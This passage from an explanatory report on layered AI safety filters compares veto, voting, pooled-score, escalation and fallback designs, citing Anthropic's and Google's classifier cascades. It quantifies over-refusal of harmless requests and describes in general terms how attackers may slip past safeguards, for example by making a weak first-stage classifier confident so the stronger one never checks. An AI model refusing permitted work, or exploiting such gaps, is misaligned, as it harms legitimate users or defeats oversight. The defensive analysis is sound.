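*JOVE* (2026) applies a version of this method to language models, but it divides up the risk of missing a deadline. It schedules tasks whose steps run one after another or in parallel, and it allows more risk on the steps that determine when the whole task finishes. For example, if one path has a single step and another has four, allowing more risk on the short path would help little.

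### The equal-trade-off rule

Layers that guard against the same hazard need a different rule because their miss rates multiply. Suppose two independent layers must jointly miss no more than *M*:

*m*₁ × *m*₂ = *M*

If the operator cuts the first layer's misses by 1% of their current level, the second layer's misses can rise by about 1% without changing the product. The cut adds false alarms in the first layer, and the rise removes some in the second. If it removes more than the cut adds, the operator should make the change, and then repeat it until the two amounts are equal. At the best division, therefore,

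*m*₁ × (rise in *f*₁ per unit fall in *m*₁) = *m*₂ × (rise in *f*₂ per unit fall in *m*₂)

To satisfy the equation, the operator should set the layers so that the same proportional cut in misses adds the same number of false alarms in each. The equation is a close approximation when false alarms are independent and rare. It applies as long as the operator can make both layers slightly stricter or slightly looser. If one layer adds more false alarms than the other for the same proportional cut at every setting, the operator should switch it off.

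This example uses two layers whose scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier example. The centres of the harmless and harmful curves are 3 standard deviations apart in the weaker layer and 4 apart in the stronger one. The target is a joint miss rate of 1%.

The operator should make the sharper layer stricter and the weaker one looser, rather than let each miss 10% of harmful requests. At 10% each, the weaker layer flags 4.3% of harmless requests and the sharper one 0.3%, so together they block 4.6%. Cutting a layer's misses from 10% to 9.9% would add 0.052 percentage points of false alarms in the weaker layer but only 0.006 in the sharper one.

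| Weaker layer misses | Sharper layer misses | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 29% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2% | 2.7% |
| Switched off | 1% | 4.7% |

The best division gives the weaker layer a miss rate of about 29% and the other layer about 3.5%. At that point, cutting either layer's miss rate by 1% of its value blocks about 0.017 percentage points more harmless requests. The stack gives the same protection as one with equal miss rates but blocks fewer than half as many harmless requests. A team that tested the weaker layer alone might consider its 29% miss rate unacceptable.

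Miss rates near the best ones do almost as well, so the operator doesn't need exact figures. Setting equal miss rates is hardly better than removing the weaker layer. If the operator limited each layer's miss rate to 0.5%, the mistake described earlier, the stack would block 39% of harmless requests.

When scores follow bell curves, even a weak layer is worth keeping at a loose setting, where it flags only the highest scores and raises almost no false alarms. Real classifiers, such as the overconfident one in Parallax's strictest configuration, may have no such setting. The operator must then either accept the false alarms or switch the classifier off.

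### Dividing caution when misses are correlated

The result changes if the two layers tend to miss the same harmful requests. Suppose their scores on harmful requests have a correlation of 0.5, while their false alarms remain independent. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, their misses have a φ of 0.25, below the 0.43 that Yang measured between two Claude judges.

The settings that were best before, 29% and 3.5%, now let 2.6% of harmful requests through instead of 1%. The operator has to make the stack stricter to get back to 1%.

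| Settings that jointly miss 1% | Weaker layer misses | Sharper layer misses | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal miss rates | 4.3% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Best division | 40% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Sharper layer only | – | 1% | 4.7% |

Giving both layers the same miss rate is now much worse than using the sharper layer alone. Even with the best division, the weaker layer hardly helps, because the sharper layer already catches most of the requests that the weaker one flags.

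The equal-trade-off rule still works if the operator applies it to the whole stack. The operator credits a layer only with the harmful requests it catches and all the others miss. At the best division, tightening any layer slightly blocks the same number of additional harmless requests for each additional harmful request the stack stops. An operator can measure this directly, without assuming the layers are independent.

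### Lessons from face detection

Image-recognition engineers faced the same problem with cascades, which are chains of simple classifiers that look for faces in a photograph. Each stage can reject a small area of the image, and the cascade reports a face only if every stage accepts that area. A face corresponds to a harmless request that should get through, and everything else corresponds to a harmful one.

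Sun, Rehg and Bobick (2004), in *Automatic Cascade Training with Perturbation Bias*, point out that many divisions give the same total. If errors are independent, two stages that each accept 99.9% of faces and 70% of areas without faces do as well as one stage that accepts 99.8% and 49%. They criticize the common practice of giving every stage the same target, because some stages can meet it easily while others can meet it only by rejecting many faces.

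One of their examples compares two settings for the first stage. The stricter setting accepts 98.85% of faces and 53.85% of other areas, and the looser one accepts 99.5% and 69.55%. The looser setting would keep more faces in a cascade of identical, independent stages that has to let through only one in a million of the other areas. It would need 38 stages and keep 83% of the faces, while the stricter setting would need about 22 stages and keep 77%.

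Sun and colleagues chose each stage's setting by its effect on the whole cascade. In a test on 9,000 faces and about 9.6 million other images, this method consistently outperformed giving every stage the same target.

*Classifier Performance* (Luo, 2008), a patent assigned to Hewlett-Packard, describes a practical way to adjust existing stages. A computer tries a small change to each stage's threshold and measures the effect on the whole cascade. It keeps the change with the best trade-off between correct detections and false positives, then repeats the process. A final search adjusts several thresholds together, because a series of single changes can miss the best combination.

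An operator of a veto stack could use the same procedure, starting with loose thresholds and repeatedly tightening the one that stops the most additional harmful requests for each additional harmless one it blocks, until the stack meets its target. Because each trial runs the whole stack, the measurements include the effects of correlated misses and any interactions between layers.

### Layers of protection analysis

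Chemical plants have long used a simpler method called layers of protection analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, set it out in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). An analyst takes one accident scenario at a time, estimates how often its first cause occurs, and multiplies that by each protective layer's probability of failure.

Suppose a valve sticks open once in ten years and could overfill a tank. An operator who hears an alarm fails to respond one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. An accident would then occur once in 10,000 years. If the company will accept no more than one accident in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails no more than one time in ten, such as an automatic shutdown system.

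The international standard IEC 61511 covers safety systems in the process industries and grades them by how often they may fail when needed. The lowest grade allows failure between one time in ten and one in a hundred, and each higher grade is ten times stricter. Under the standard, an analyst may not assume that a plant's ordinary control system reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, however well it has performed, unless the company builds it to the standard's requirements for safety equipment.

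A company can credit a layer only if the layer can stop the accident by itself, can be tested, and doesn't depend on the initial cause or on another credited layer. Two shutdown systems that use the same sensor would normally count as one. IEC 61511 also requires companies to assess whether a common cause could disable several layers.

Under rules like these, many AI safeguards would earn less credit than their developers might expect. Analysts often assume that a person responding to an alarm reduces risk by a factor of ten, provided the person has enough time and clear instructions. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so their review reduced the risk by a factor of about 1.16. Two judges built on the same language model would probably count as one layer.

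But looking for shared parts isn't enough for AI systems. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes. Industrial analysis also assumes that a valve sticks by accident, whereas an attacker can keep looking for a request that every layer misses. An AI developer could borrow the method's caution about how much credit to give each layer, but it would still have to measure how often the layers miss the same attacks.

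### Numerical targets in AI frameworks

The 2025 safety frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explain when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, but they set no total probability of harm to divide among hazards or layers. They define levels of dangerous capability and describe the required protection mostly in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no numerical limit on the acceptable probability.

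xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 does include a numerical target. The company aims for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This limits the miss rate in a test, which is only part of the risk. The probability of harm also depends on how often people make such requests and what they can do with the answers.

Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must define measurable levels of risk, but they can base those levels on a model's capabilities without estimating a probability of harm. Companies revise their frameworks often, and later versions may be more specific.

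Developers set numerical budgets for false alarms, such as the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues used. This is the reverse of a risk budget, because it limits the burden on users and the remaining risk depends on how good the classifier is. A false-alarm budget is much easier to apply than a risk budget, because a developer can count flagged conversations every day.

### Harms too rare to measure

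The main objection to risk budgets for AI is that nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Even a miss rate takes many tests to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a stack misses fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests, a developer needs to test about 3,000 of them and have at least one layer catch each one.

Testing the layers separately requires far fewer tests than testing the whole stack, but it assumes that the layers fail independently, which the evidence gives little reason to trust. A layer that catches 29 out of 29 harmful requests probably misses fewer than 10%, and three such layers would jointly miss less than 0.1% if they were independent. Confirming that joint rate without assuming independence would take thousands of tests on the whole stack. Even then, tests on known attacks cannot establish how often the stack would miss a new one.

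Optimising the division can worsen the effect of estimation errors, because it relies most on whichever layer looks best. Suppose the sharper layer in the independent example was less accurate than it appeared in tests, with its two curves 3.5 standard deviations apart instead of 4. The stack would then let through 2.2% of harmful requests with the thresholds for equal miss rates and 2.7% with the supposedly best thresholds, compared with the 1% target. An operator who is unsure of the estimates has good reason to choose a division between the two.

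The objection is weaker against using a budget to compare settings. The equal-trade-off rule can be applied without estimating how likely a disaster is, because that probability affects both settings equally. If one division of caution stops the same attacks as another but blocks half as many harmless requests, it is better whether the attacks are common or very rare.

### Choosing the total

Someone must still decide how much risk to accept, because that can't be determined by calculation alone. In other industries, regulators often set or approve this limit. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly choose their own limits, although they receive the income from a release and other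 people bear much of the risk.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies define acceptable levels of risk and use them to help set capability thresholds. They argued that companies should still base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities can be measured more reliably than risks.

Every set of thresholds accepts some amount of risk, even if the operator never chooses a figure for it. The thresholds also determine how many false alarms the operator accepts to stop one more harmful request, and the operator can calculate that number. Suppose making a biology filter slightly stricter blocks 20,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops, while doing the same to a fraud filter blocks 200. These settings are consistent only if the average harmful biology request that gets through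 does 100 times as much harm as the average fraudulent one.

Loosening the biology filter and tightening the fraud filter could stop about 100 more fraudulent requests for every additional harmful biology request that gets through, without blocking more harmless requests. This would prevent more harm if the operator thinks a harmful biology request is only 10 times as harmful as a fraudulent one. If the operator thinks it is 1,000 times as harmful, the biology filter should be stricter and the fraud filter looser.

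## Voting, escalation and fallback instead of separate vetoes

When any single layer can veto a request, every false alarm becomes a refusal, however well the operator has set the thresholds. The operator can avoid this by requiring several layers to agree before refusing, adding up their scores, sending flagged requests to a better check, or responding to a flag with something milder than a refusal.

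### Counting votes

Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and flag 2% of harmless ones. The operator could block a request if any layer flags it, if at least two do, or only if all three do. The last column assumes a million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Block if | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Number of harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
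| Any layer flags | 0.1% | 5.9% | 58,800 |
| At least two flag | 2.8% | 0.12% | 1,180 |
| All three flag | 27.1% | Under 0.001% | 8 |

The majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single layer, which misses 10% of harmful requests and blocks 2% of harmless ones. Compared with the veto rule, it lets through about three more of the 100 harmful requests and blocks about 57,600 fewer harmless ones.

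A false-alarm rate of 2% is optimistic on difficult test material. The benchmark *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models. One of them, PolyGuard-8B, had low rates of both errors on prompts, missing 9.6% of the unsafe ones and flagging 9.1% of the safe ones. Three independent guards with those rates would block 25% of safe prompts under a veto rule, but 2.3% under a majority rule.

### What a single flag is worth

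The majority rule does well because a single flag is weak evidence when two other layers have passed the request. This table groups the same million requests by how many layers flag them.

| Layers that flag | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Chance that such a request is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 941,100 | 1 in 9.4 million |
| One | 2.7 | 57,600 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Two | 24.3 | 1,180 | 1 in 50 |
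| Three | 72.9 | 8 | 9 in 10 |

The veto rule blocks a request that gets one flag and two passes, even though such a request is less likely to be harmful than the average request before screening, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A given layer is 45 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one (90% against 2%), and 9.8 times as likely to pass a harmless request as a harmful one (98% against 10%). Two passes therefore outweigh one flag, because 9.8 × 9.8 is about 96, which is more than 45.

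Blocking requests with one flag can still be right if letting a harmful request through is more than about 21,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

### Weighted votes and pooled scores

Engineers who work with networks of radars and other sensors face the same choice. Each sensor sends a yes or no to a central computer, which has to decide whether a target is present. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for combining the verdicts. It multiplies together factors like the 45 and the 9.8 above, which statisticians call likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

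total = sum of ln((1 − *m*) / *f*) over the layers that flag, minus sum of ln((1 − *f*) / *m*) over the layers that pass

The system blocks if the total exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common harm is and how serious each kind of error is. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997), a review of the field, explains that the rule reduces to counting votes if the layers are identical.

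If the layers differ in accuracy, the more accurate ones should count for more. Suppose one layer misses 5% of harmful requests and falsely flags 0.5% of harmless ones, while two weaker layers each miss 30% and falsely flag 5%. If only the accurate layer flags a request, the odds of harm are multiplied by 19. If only the two weak layers flag it, the odds are multiplied by about 10. A simple majority would block the request flagged by the weak layers and allow the one flagged by the accurate layer, although the one it allows is more likely to be harmful.

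Even weighted votes discard information, because a verdict doesn't show whether a score was just above the threshold or far above it. A system that pools scores instead converts each layer's score into a likelihood ratio and combines the ratios. When scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier examples, this means adding the scores. The next table shows the difference for three independent layers that could each be set to miss 10% and flag 2%. In every row, the operator adjusts the thresholds until the whole system misses 0.1% of harmful requests.

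| Rule | Misses by each layer | False alarms by each layer | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer flags | 10% | 2% | 5.9% |
| At least two flag | 1.8% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| All three flag | 0.03% | 53% | 14.6% |
| The sum of the scores is high | – | – | 0.36% |

For the same protection, pooling blocks about a sixteenth as many harmless requests as the veto rule does. It can catch a request that all three layers rate as slightly suspicious, and allow a request that only one layer rates that way.

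### What pooling requires

The operator has to know how each layer's scores, or at least its error rates, differ between harmful and harmless requests. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* (1997) notes that these rates are not readily available in practice and proposes estimating them from the combined system's own decisions. That method is risky for safety layers, because a harmful request that the whole system misses would count as evidence that the layers were right to pass it.

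Chair and Varshney's rule also assumes that the layers err independently. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends it to correlated errors, but the extended rule needs correlations for every pair of layers, every group of three and so on. Five layers require 26 correlations for harmful requests and another 26 for harmless ones. Few operators have enough examples of harmful requests to estimate them all.

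Correlation also removes much of the benefit of pooling. If the three layers' scores had a correlation of 0.5 among both harmful and harmless requests, the pooled system would have to block 16% of harmless requests to miss only 0.1% of harmful ones, compared with 40% for a single layer and 0.36% for the pooled system with uncorrelated scores.

Sending scores instead of verdicts can use a lot of power in battery-powered sensors, but it adds almost no overhead between programs in a data centre. The bigger problem for stacked AI safety layers is that some layers produce no score. A model that declines a request returns only a refusal, and fixed rules either match or don't.

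### Where a veto is still better

Voting works only among layers that check for the same danger. In the earlier example, where a user asked an assistant for documents they had no right to read, a majority vote would have overruled access control, the only layer that stopped any attempts.

Layers that share blind spots can also outvote a layer that doesn't share them. In Yang's test, the rule layer and Opus both missed only 7 dangerous actions. If an operator added Haiku and switched from a veto to a majority vote, all 29 actions that Haiku and Opus both missed would get through, even those that the rule layer caught. The number of misses would at least quadruple, even though Haiku is fairly accurate.

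Attackers benefit from voting too. Under a veto rule they have to get past every layer, but under a majority rule only two of three. With pooled scores, a request that one layer rates as extremely safe might get through even if the others rate it as suspicious. An operator can limit how much any single layer can lower the total risk score, and can keep a veto for the few actions that should never happen.

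### Escalation

An operator can also run the layers in sequence. Under escalation, a first stage screens everything, and whatever it flags goes to a more accurate second stage that makes the decision. If *m*₂ and *f*₂ are the second stage's error rates on the requests that reach it, then

misses = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂

false refusals = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Suppose the first stage is very sensitive, missing 1% of harmful requests and flagging 15.6% of harmless ones. It would be unusable for most purposes if it could veto requests, but if it escalates them to the second stage instead, those false alarms only require some extra computing. The table assumes that the two stages err independently.

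| Second stage misses | Second stage flags falsely | Misses of the pair | False refusals of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 15.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The second stage alone would miss 10% of harmful requests and block 2% of harmless ones. Both figures are lower in the middle row because the operator has used part of the reduction in false refusals to make the second stage stricter. In practice, the gain is usually smaller, since a harmless request that confuses one classifier is more likely to confuse another.

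Even a perfect second stage could not bring the misses below 1% in this example, because it never receives the requests that the first stage passes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that attackers may be able to exploit this by making the weak classifier confident that a prompt is safe, so that the strong one never checks it. On a fixed set of test prompts, however, some two-stage systems did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. The researchers think this happened because the two classifiers made different errors, so the weak one removed many more of the strong one's false alarms than of its correct detections.

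### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed test of escalation in a commercial system. It tested Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples that the company generates from written rules about what is allowed. The filters are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues changed the system in three steps and had outside testers attack each version.

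The older version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and either could veto the exchange based on only that part. The first step was to replace both with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together and makes one decision.

The second step was escalation. A classifier about a third the size of the main classifier screened all traffic, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It sent about 10% of traffic to the main classifier. In the third step, a probe on the model's activations replaced the smaller classifier as the screen and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The final decision on those cases used a pooled score, 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the main classifier's.

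The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A serious failure in the table means that one attack got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Refusals on production traffic | Computing cost (older version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
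| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many failures per query as the separate classifiers, and about half as many refusals. The reduction in failures is uncertain because the counts are small. If both systems had the same true failure rate, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

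Escalation then greatly reduced the computing the system needed, without a measurable loss of protection. In the two-stage version, the small classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining computing because it ran on everything. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers of 2025.

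Anthropic also reports that refusals on production traffic fell from 0.38% with the original classifiers to 0.05%. Most of that fall came before the three changes, since Anthropic's later rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate versions, but its refusal rate is very low for a system with such a sensitive first stage. The probe escalated about 110 conversations for each one the system refused, so if the probe alone could veto, the system would have refused 5.5% of traffic.

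The pooled score worked well because the probe and the classifier made different errors. On attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, which is another reason not to use it alone.

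The tests don't show that the system is unbeatable. Nobody found an attack on the final version that worked on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the main programme found such attacks on the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Google's probe cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a similar design for Gemini, with two thresholds on the probe instead of one. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. This saves computing on obvious attacks, but a harmless prompt that scores above the upper threshold is flagged without a second check.

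A cascade that passed 8% of prompts from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone. Cascades could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost.

The probe and Flash had different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. But on new attacks written by another model, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The cascade's advantage is uncertain, both because the error bars mostly overlap and because the team chose the best settings using the test data. The study covers only prompts about cyberattacks, not answers.

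Error here is a weighted sum in which the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as the miss rate, and the false alarm rate on harmless security questions counts less than half as much as the miss rate. A developer with other priorities would choose different thresholds and might prefer a different cascade.

### Output review in a small system

A second check may also contribute very little. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a filter around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. The filter, Jev, is a model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's question, such as whether a prompt is harmful. They compared three configurations:

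- **No filter.** The model received every prompt.
- **Input filter.** Jev blocked any prompt it scored at 0.5 or above.
- **Tiered filter.** Jev blocked prompts at 0.9 or above and allowed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev then reviewed it.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous. The fourth row of the table shows the tiered filter without its output review. They calculated that row from the recorded results instead of running this version of the filter separately.

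| Configuration | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered filter | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiered filter without output review | 6.5% | 1.6% |

Output review reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5% to 5.6% but raised false refusals from 1.6% to 4.0%. It blocked answers to seven harmful prompts (19% of those it reviewed) and six harmless ones (14%), so it was hardly better than chance at telling them apart. Some of the answers it allowed to harmful prompts may have been innocuous, because a small model doesn't always give the harmful help a prompt asks for.

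One likely reason for the poor result is that Jev received only the answer, while an exchange classifier would also have received the question. Jev blocked an answer about how to choke an opponent in judo, and that answer might look less dangerous next to a question about a sport.

Most of the tiered filter's advantage over the input filter on false refusals comes from the thresholds. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the input filter's threshold to 0.765, it matched the original tiered filter by refusing 4.0% of harmless prompts, and it answered fewer harmful ones (4.6%). When they retuned the tiered filter too, it answered 3.9% of harmful prompts, about five fewer out of 720 than the retuned input filter.

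Even that gain may not be real, since they chose these settings on the same prompts they used to measure the results. When they chose the settings on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, both designs answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones. The tiered setting that did best on the first group had no output review. This was a single split of a small collection, so output review might still help elsewhere. But an operator should retune the simple filter before adding a second check.

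### What a flag can trigger

Once a system decides that a request is suspicious, it can refuse or respond in another way, and each response leaves a harmful user with something different.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | What a harmful user may still get |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Nothing from this request |
| Partial safe answer | Missing details | General information |
| Fallback to a weaker model | A weaker answer | Whatever help the weaker model gives |
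| Identity check | Delay, paperwork and perhaps rejection | Full help, if they pass |
| Human review | Delay | Full help, if the reviewer errs |

OpenAI introduced partial answers, which it calls safe-completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI trains the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of only choosing whether to comply or refuse. For instance, a model asked about a toxin might explain the symptoms and treatment but not how to produce it. This suits questions whose purpose is unclear, because the answer can be safe whatever the user intends. But it relies on the model to identify which details are dangerous.

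Fallback doesn't require that judgment, but it does require a weaker model that can't do the same harm, so Anthropic doesn't use it for everything. According to its support page for the Fable models, Anthropic blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The weaker model also has its own safeguards, so a request that falls back may still be refused.

Identity checks use information that a classifier cannot find in a prompt. The same question about a software flaw may come from a defender or a criminal, and verifying who is asking may distinguish them better than lowering a classifier's threshold. OpenAI considers applicants' identity and intended use before granting access to its Daybreak programme for defensive security work. Anthropic checks the legitimacy and security practices of organisations whose users it exempts from certain classifiers.

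These checks make errors too. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that an OpenAI programme rejected them after they passed its identity check, although Anthropic's equivalent had accepted them immediately. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a wrongly rejected expert loses access to a whole category of work, not just one answer.

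Human review is the most limited response, because of both alarm fatigue and the time it takes. In a service with a million conversations a day, Anthropic's final probe would escalate 55,000 of them. Having people review them all, at two minutes each, would take more than 1,800 hours a day. Reviewing only the 0.05% of conversations that the full system refuses would take about 17 hours.

### Why a cheaper response justifies a lower threshold

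If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, responding to it is worthwhile when

*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost to a harmless user

Suppose refusing a harmful request prevents 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one causes. The system should then refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If falling back to a weaker model causes a tenth as much harm to harmless users as refusal and prevents just as much harm from harmful ones, the system should fall back when the chance is above about 1 in 100,000. If the weaker model still gives harmful users half the help, fallback prevents only half the harm, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 50,000.

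In the bell-curve example, suppose that the best threshold for refusals misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones. If a milder response prevents just as much harm but burdens users a tenth as much for each harmless request flagged, the best threshold drops until the layer misses 2.4% and flags 8.6%. The layer then flags more than four times as many harmless requests, but the total burden on users falls by more than half. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and fallback to another model.

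The same reasoning applies to escalation. A first stage that only triggers another automated check has almost no effect on a harmless user, so it can flag freely.

### When fallback hides the cost

The calculation depends on the average harm from fallback, but fallback harms some users far more than others. Someone who asks about a blood test may get an equally good answer from the weaker model. A virologist who needs the stronger model's abilities may lose as much as they would from a refusal, and the lower threshold now flags them more often.

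Benchmark scores from the Fable 5 launch show how an average can conceal this. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored the model once with fallback answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

The two GPQA scores also show that fallback can work well. The gap between them means that, for at least 37% of all the questions, Fable 5's classifiers blocked the question and the weaker model then answered it correctly. A user lost little on those questions. Fallback may work less well on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while tasks diverted to the weaker model had a pass rate of 17.6%. The diverted tasks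 may also have been harder, so fallback may not account for the whole difference.

A single false alarm can affect more than one answer, because in Anthropic's apps the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If a classifier wrongly flags the fifth message of a twenty-message conversation and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model writes 16 of the 20 answers. Switching back may not help for long, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files and search results, so the flag may not concern anything the user typed.

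A developer who counts only refusals will miss the effect of fallbacks. Anthropic tells users when the model changes and labels the answer, but some benchmark testers still had to search separate log files to find out which model had answered. To measure the effect, a developer would need to count fallbacks separately for each field of work, including all the later messages that the weaker model answers. It could then run a sample of the harmless messages through both models and compare the answers.
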